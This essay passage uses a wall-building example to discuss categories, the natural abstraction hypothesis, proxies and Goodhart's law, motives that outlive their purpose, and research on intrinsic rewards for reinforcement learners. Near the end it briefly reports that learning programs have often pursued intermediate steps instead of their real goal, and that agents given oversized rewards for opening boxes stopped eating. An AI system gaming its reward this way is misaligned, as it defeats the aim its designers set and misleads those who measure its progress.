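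We can put another of Davis's arguments in terms of walls. Suppose a valley has equal numbers of two kinds of wall. Garden walls have six courses and are one brick thick, and flood walls have twelve courses and are three bricks thick. Someone who puts them all in one category and uses no finer distinction must predict a thickness of two bricks, which no wall has. If she sees twelve courses and predicts three bricks, she is still using the distinction, even if she calls both kinds by the same name, and her predictions would be worse without it.

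Davis also describes companies that give workers grander titles without changing their jobs. At first, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the other third have high pay and a grand title. The title therefore reveals the pay exactly, and carries about 0.92 bits of information about it. Then half of the badly paid workers receive grand titles. The title now carries only about 0.25 bits, and a grand title means high pay only half the time. The workers may enjoy their new titles, but titles are now less useful to someone looking for a well-paid job.

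Alexander and Davis disagree partly about which steps involve values. A partition's value to an agent depends on the agent's utility function and the probabilities of the states. Alexander is right that purposes matter, because without a utility function we can't say whether sorting walls by height is better than sorting them by parity. But the agent's wishes don't affect the probabilities, which supports Davis. Once the owner has decided to protect the field, preferring parity doesn't make it a good way to sort the four walls.

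Davis accepts that his clusters don't determine every boundary. If the walls in a valley range evenly from eight to sixteen courses, no gap divides them into clusters. The owner should still separate walls of twelve or more courses from the rest, because only those keep out the flood. That boundary depends on the river as well as on the owner's interest in the field.

Alexander's view fits better when people use a category to decide how to treat something. A council may list a wall as a protected monument because it wants nobody to alter it, and the listing needn't reflect any natural group of walls. Davis could answer that such a label predicts how people will treat the wall. He grants something similar about job titles, since a title on a staff list predicts the title on a business card. He objects when people change a label because they like the new one and expect others to keep drawing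 the old conclusions.

### What can be known from a distance

If the world has clusters of its own, agents with different aims might find the same ones. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of agents will learn to use the same concepts. The researcher John Wentworth has developed this hypothesis, and readers of one of his posts were the first to contrast a wall's height with its brick parity.

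The argument is that most details of a thing have no noticeable effect many causal steps away, which usually also means far away in space. Noise wipes out some of the detail at each step, until only a much shorter summary survives. An agent at that distance can learn only the summary, and only the summary affects what happens there. So agents with very different aims should end up tracking the same few features.

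The wall's height belongs in such a summary because it affects the field and a neighbour can judge it roughly from across the valley. Parity is a poor candidate because one careless count can get it wrong.

Suppose an inspector counts a wall of 84 bricks and misses each brick with probability 0.01, independently of the others. She misses 0.84 bricks on average. She reports the right parity if she misses an even number. To find the chance of this, score each counted brick as 1 and each missed brick as −1, and multiply the scores together. The product is 1 if she missed an even number and −1 if she missed an odd number. The average score of one brick is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the average of the product is 0.98⁸⁴, or about 0.18. Therefore

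$$P(\text{right parity}) = \frac{1 + 0.98^{84}}{2} \approx 0.59$$

A coin toss would give the right parity half the time, so her count is only slightly better.

The same count indicates height very reliably. With seven bricks in every course, a low wall of eleven courses has 77 bricks and a high wall of twelve has 84. She never counts a brick twice, so a total of 78 or more proves that the wall is high. She gets 77 or fewer from a high wall only if she misses at least seven bricks, which happens less than once in 40,000 counts.

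Each missed brick changes the total by one, which reverses the parity but rarely makes eleven courses look like twelve. The contrast is greater in a larger wall. With 492 bricks, the inspector has about a 50.002% chance of getting the parity right, but would typically miss only about five bricks, far fewer than the 41 in a course.

### Objections from the observer

The first difficulty is that the amount of noise depends on who is looking. An inspector who photographs the wall and checks each brick might have a 0.0001 chance of missing any given brick, so she would get the parity of the 84 bricks right about 99% of the time. The person betting on parity would gladly pay for this inspection. The hypothesis allows for a few such people, since it is a claim about many agents, not all. But it holds only if most agents have senses and positions similar enough for the same information to reach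 them.

Agents also differ in how much they can remember, and the two locks show that this difference alone can change what is worth remembering. Wentworth has a possible reply, which *Natural Abstraction* discusses. Trees of the same species are alike largely because their DNA is alike. People don't memorise the DNA sequences, yet they recognise the species and use the concept to reason about one tree from another. An agent may therefore be able to refer to a summary that is too large for it to store. *Natural Abstraction* describes this as intuitively plausible but gives no formal model of how it works.

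A different problem comes from *checksums*, which are small pieces of information that people add to a message so the receiver can detect errors. The simplest checksum is a parity digit. Suppose the builder orders 84 bricks and sends the number in binary as 1010100. This has three ones, so the builder adds a fourth at the end to make the count even. If noise turns the second digit into a one, the first seven digits mean 116. But the message has five ones, so the merchant knows there is an error and asks the builder to send it again.

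Parity is useful here because a single error reverses it, which is also why it was useless to the distant neighbour. If noise changes each of the eight digits with probability 0.01, about 7.7% of messages contain an error, and the parity check detects about 97% of those. It misses a faulty message only when noise has changed an even number of digits. In a message of 84 digits, two or more errors would be common, and a single parity digit would catch only about 72% of the faulty messages.

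So parity is a natural feature to track in some settings. Almost anyone who wants to receive a message correctly has a reason to check its parity, whatever its content, provided that the sender follows the parity rule and the line is fairly reliable. Bricklayers could create the same kind of reason by always using an even number of bricks in a wall. An owner who carefully counted an odd number would then know that a brick had probably gone missing.

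## When a useful feature comes to be valued for itself

An owner who counts the bricks in a wall because an odd total means that one is missing cares about missing bricks, not whether the total is odd or even. But after counting every spring for thirty years, the owner may feel uneasy about an odd total even in a wall that nobody meant to build with an even number of bricks.

John Stuart Mill described this kind of change in *Utilitarianism* (1863). People first want money only for what it will buy, but many come to want it for itself, and some would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought people could come to love virtue in the same way. Because he held that happiness is the only thing anyone wants as an end, he had to say that a miser's money had become part of the miser's happiness. That makes his claim about happiness hard to test, since anything a person wanted for itself would count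 as part of their happiness. We can simply say that the miser's utility function now gives a higher number to an outcome with more money, even if he will never spend any.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives can outlive the needs that first produced them. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has become a rich banker. A good workman may keep doing careful work when neither his pay nor anyone's praise depends on it.

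### Remembering the value and forgetting the reason

Suppose the river rises to a different level each year but never above the twelfth course of the wall. Each of the first twelve courses costs 4 to lay and prevents damage worth 6 to the field over the wall's life. Each course above the twelfth also costs 4 but prevents no damage. A builder who works out what each course will do before laying it stops at twelve.

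This takes effort, so a busy builder may just remember that a course is worth 6. He compares 6 with 4 and lays the thirteenth course for the same reason he laid the twelfth.

A program that uses Q-learning stores values like this, with no record of why an action's value is high. Suppose the builder also learns from results, and after each course moves his estimate a tenth of the way towards what that course achieved. If he can see that the thirteenth course and its successors prevent nothing, his estimate falls:

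$$6 \to 5.4 \to 4.86 \to 4.37 \to 3.94$$

After the sixteenth course, his estimate is below the cost of 4, so he stops, having wasted 16 on four courses. But he may not be able to tell that they were wasted, because the field stays dry every year. If he gives each new course its usual share of the credit, his estimate stays at 6.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe how psychologists used this kind of fading to separate learned motives from built-in ones. Clark Hull had proposed that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through things the animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding, but it stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it. The chance to explore doesn't lose its appeal in this way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore instead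 of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new space. Most psychologists concluded that animals don't explore merely because they have learned that exploring leads to food.

Allport's sailor is a harder case, because he learned to love the sea yet still loves it after becoming a banker. One possible explanation is that he is like a Q-learning program, which revises its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action. He never goes to sea without pay, so he never finds out what going is worth to him now.

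A builder who keeps adding courses may be relying on an outdated estimate, in which case he would stop if he learned that the extra courses were useless. But if he has come to value courses for themselves, he would want more of them even if the river dried up.

### Building past the twelfth course

The second builder values each course at 6 and spends 4 on it, so by his own measure he gains 2 every time. Judged by the original aim of protecting the field, he gains 2 from each of the first twelve courses and loses 4 on each later one.

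| Courses | Damage prevented | Cost | Worth by the original aim | Worth to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 72 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 15 | 72 | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| 18 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 36 |

At eighteen courses, the wall has cost as much as it has saved, and the builder is still pleased with each new course.

The number of courses is a *proxy*, a feature that someone measures or pursues in place of what they value. Up to twelve courses, the proxy is perfect, because a higher wall is always better for the field. The builder goes wrong by pursuing height beyond that point, where it no longer helps. This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control.

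A proxy can also fail within its usual range. Suppose the owner pays a contractor 6 for each course. A course of bricks costs the contractor 4, but a course of thin roof tiles costs only 1, so he earns 5 on it instead of 2. Twelve courses of tiles aren't tall enough to keep out the flood. The number of courses had been a good guide to height because nobody counted tiles as courses until the owner started paying by the course.

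Both failures show up as a gap between the proxy and the aim, where the number of courses rises but flood damage doesn't fall. To find the gap, the owner has to measure the damage separately and check how much of it the last course prevented. An average over the whole wall can hide the problem. If a wall of fifteen courses prevents 72 worth of damage, the average is 4.8 per course, which looks like good value when each course costs 4, even if the last three prevent nothing.

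The check shows that the builder is no longer serving the field, but not that he should stop adding courses. If he values courses for themselves and pays for the bricks, he is spending his own money on something he likes. He is mistaken only if he still thinks he is protecting the field, or if he would stop liking courses once he saw where that liking came from. An owner who hired him to protect the field has a better reason to complain.

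### Old values in the way a person divides things up

A person's past values may survive even when none of her present preferences reflect them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. The lunch question can affect what she eats, because someone who asks it may end up with a different meal from someone who asks whether to have something spicy.

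Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because the way she divides up her options is part of her valuing. She begins with a case where dividing up options is not part of valuing. Suppose a designer builds three robots for a hedge maze, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The designer first decides what to reward and then gives each robot the distinctions it needs, such as the height of the hedges or the weight of the obstacles. We could guess each robot's job from its distinctions, but they only reflect its aims and add nothing to them.

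People get their distinctions from many sources besides their present aims. Aronowitz cites a study in which French and German speakers watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is also when they tend to use a new verb. Other distinctions come from a person's past. Keeping old ones could even be sensible, because re-sorting every memory after a change of mind takes effort, and the person may change her mind again. Aronowitz concludes that we can't assume people's distinctions merely reflect what they want now.

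There is little evidence for this last step. The study of French and German speakers shows that speakers of different languages divide events differently, but not that the divisions contain values. Aronowitz says she found no attempts to test whether past values survive in present distinctions, though she thinks their survival would follow from what psychologists know about memory. If we offered Masha two lunches that differed only in whether they mixed meat and dairy, she would presumably be indifferent, so by the earlier test for terminal value, she doesn't value keeping them apart for its own sake.

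Aronowitz has a wider notion of valuing, which leads to different advice. On the ordinary view, Masha should drop her old distinctions because they no longer serve any purpose. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and could become consistent either by dropping the distinctions or by caring about them again. Another of her characters, Zaid, spends so much time with a brother who loves birds that he starts to sort things by how they affect birds. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to start caring about birds. That is plausible for Zaid because birds may well deserve his concern. It is less plausible for the bookkeeper who recorded the number of bricks every spring, because filling in a ledger column doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to want the number to be even.

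### Why a creature that knows little may need extra ends

Valuing a useful feature for itself saves effort, though so far it has looked like a defect. In the forum post *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, the writer aims to be loyal and doesn't calculate what each loyal act will achieve. This lets the writer make decisions when tired or rushed, but it has also kept the writer in jobs and friendships that, judged from outside, might not be the best use of time.

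In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want so many things besides descendants, if evolution favours creatures that leave more of them. In their model, a creature can take or pass up an option, such as eating food that is risky to get. It succeeds, perhaps by living long enough to reproduce, with probability *p* if it takes the option and *q* if it doesn't. It gets a rough signal about each probability and has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is far more reliable than the other.

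Success gives the creature a utility of 1, and taking the option gives it a further utility *y* whatever happens next. If δ is its estimate of *p* − *q*, it takes the option when

$$y + \delta > 0$$

A creature with *y* = 0 cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of *y* that makes success most likely satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$$

This means the creature should be undecided exactly when, given its signals, the option and the alternative are equally good on average.

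In one of the paper's examples, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. *q* is always ⅓, but the creature's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. If the creature cares only about success, it takes the option whenever *p* is higher than the signal. When the two are equal, it is undecided, even though *p* is then ½ on average, which is better than ⅓. It therefore passes up the option too often. The best correction is *y* = ⅓, which raises its chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.525. If it had known *q*, its chance would have been about 0.556, so liking the option for itself makes up a little under half of the loss from not knowing *q*.

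The advantage disappears if the creature judges correctly at the point where it is undecided, whatever its average error. Suppose that when the creature estimates the difference between *p* and *q* at δ, the true difference is on average 0.1 + 0.5δ. The creature is then too optimistic about good options (it estimates 0.6 when the�true average is 0.4) and too pessimistic about doubtful ones (it estimates 0 when the true average is 0.1). The best *y* is 0.2, which encourages the creature to take the option even if it usually overestimates the option's value.

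Samuelson and Swinkels use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each walk through a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and a walker who isn't bitten notices no danger. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than taking one walk, but people who get ill stop eating that kind of mushroom. A walker who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has about a 63% chance of dying within a thousand walks. People therefore benefit from a fear of snakes that doesn't go away when someone says the swamp is safe.

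A preference can even depend on something that has no effect on survival. A steak on the table is harder to resist than one a person would have to hunt for. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but were poor judges of whether they could safely skip a meal, since a famine might follow years of plenty. In one numerical example, the best push towards taking the option is ⅛ where the creature's information is good and ⅜ where it is poorer. The creature gets the stronger push by feeling worse when it passes up an option in front of it. This would be unnecessary if the same push corrected its errors in both situations. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that people's tendency to overestimate how much they will enjoy their choices may also have solved a problem of this kind.

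The argument assumes that creatures can't simply have better beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by pointing out that small random changes could easily produce a creature that likes carrots a little more, but not one born knowing about vitamin A. They also show that no single rule for reading signals would remove the need for extra preferences in a varied world. This is a mathematical model, so it shows how such preferences could help, not that any particular human preference arose this way.

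The preferences can also persist after the conditions that made them useful have gone. Putting on 20 pounds of fat before winter was once sensible, but most of Samuelson and Swinkels's readers can now ignore the urge. They recommend treating a strong feeling as evidence and asking how far to trust it. Unease about a business deal probably deserves some weight, because people have always had to judge whom to trust.

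### Programs that did better with a different reward

Singh and colleagues tested a similar idea on simulated animals. They scored each animal by how much it ate, then searched for the reward that would lead it to eat the most. The reward could differ from the score.

In their first experiment, an animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. The animal learned by Q-learning, and the experimenters tried 54,000 different rewards. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the animal's life, and then food in every closed box for the next 10,000.

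The best reward in this version gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open. A hungry animal usually received −0.05 at each step, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. This smaller penalty made opening boxes attractive even when they were empty. The animal played with them during the first half of its life, so it knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. It ate more than animals whose reward depended only on whether they had just eaten.

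The same experiment showed proxy failure. A small extra reward for opening boxes helped the animals eat, but when the reward was too large, opening boxes replaced eating as their aim. Those animals kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they didn't stop to eat.

In the second experiment, an animal looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. It couldn't see the worm from a distance or remember which corridors it had just checked. The experimenters compared three rewards over lives of 10,000 steps:

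| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the animal moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger weight on doing what it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The animal rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it expected to find worms where it had found them before. A reward for novelty kept it searching.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, looked at when this advantage disappears. They let the animal see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward was, so a better reward couldn't help. When it planned eight steps ahead, it could always foresee reaching the worm, and it did best when rewarded only for eating. The reward for novelty helped at planning depths in between, sometimes at least as much as planning two more steps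 ahead.

They also compared adding a second goal with improving the animal's memory. When the animal couldn't see the worm, the best reward let it eat about 0.075 worms per step. An animal that kept track of where it had looked ate about 0.115. So a second goal partly made up for poor memory, but improving the memory worked better.

These experiments used very small worlds, and the experimenters chose the rewards by checking thousands of lives against the real aim. Singh and colleagues still think designers should be careful about rewarding steps towards a goal, since programs have often learned to achieve the steps instead of the goal. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that searching through every possible reward becomes impractical in larger problems. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward gradually, using the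 program's experience as it runs.

Nobody ran such a search for the builder who likes courses. His liking for them would have been useful if he had been a poor judge of floods and the wall had still been low. Once the wall has twelve courses, he would do better without that liking.

### Missing a feature that has started to matter

The opposite error is to go on ignoring a feature after something has come to depend on it. The wall's first owner was right to ignore whether the number of bricks was odd or even. Then a visitor offers to bet 20 on it at even odds and lets the owner pick a side. Guessing has an expected gain of 0. Counting the bricks first costs 3 and guarantees a win, for a net gain of 17. But an owner who thinks of walls only as high or low will treat the bet as a coin toss and miss that gain.

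This error is harder to notice than building too much. The builder's bills show the money spent on useless bricks, but nothing records that the owner skipped a count. If the owner makes forty such bets on different walls, always says "even", and half the walls are even, the owner wins twenty bets and loses twenty, which looks like ordinary luck.

The owner can find the mistake by sorting the results by the feature the owner has been ignoring. "Even" won on all twenty even walls and on none of the odd ones. Grove and Koller used this comparison to decide which groups of records to pool, but here it shows that the owner should separate them. The comparison works only if somebody can still find out whether each wall was even or odd. A ledger entry of "high, lost" is no help, but a photograph of each wall would let the owner count the bricks later. That is one reason to keep records that are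 easy to keep, for aims that nobody has yet.

The owner shouldn't count every wall every year. If there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone offers the bet, knowing the parity in advance is worth at most 0.2 a year, far less than the 3 it costs to count. The owner does better to watch for changes that could make parity matter, and count only then. The owner may acquire a new aim, as the second owner did by liking even numbers, or a new option, such as a spare brick to add. Builders may start to lay the same odd number of bricks in every course, so that parity distinguishes a wall of eleven courses from one of twelve. Or someone may put up a plaque showing the total, so that nobody has to count.

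Sometimes a person knows that a feature matters and still leaves it out. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who always tries to choose what is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing and picks double because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating makes a much bigger difference, but he doesn't think about coatings while he is choosing. He could catch the mistake by first asking what makes birds fly into windows, and only then deciding which kinds of window to compare. More information about windows wouldn't help him, nor would a better comparison of single and double glazing.
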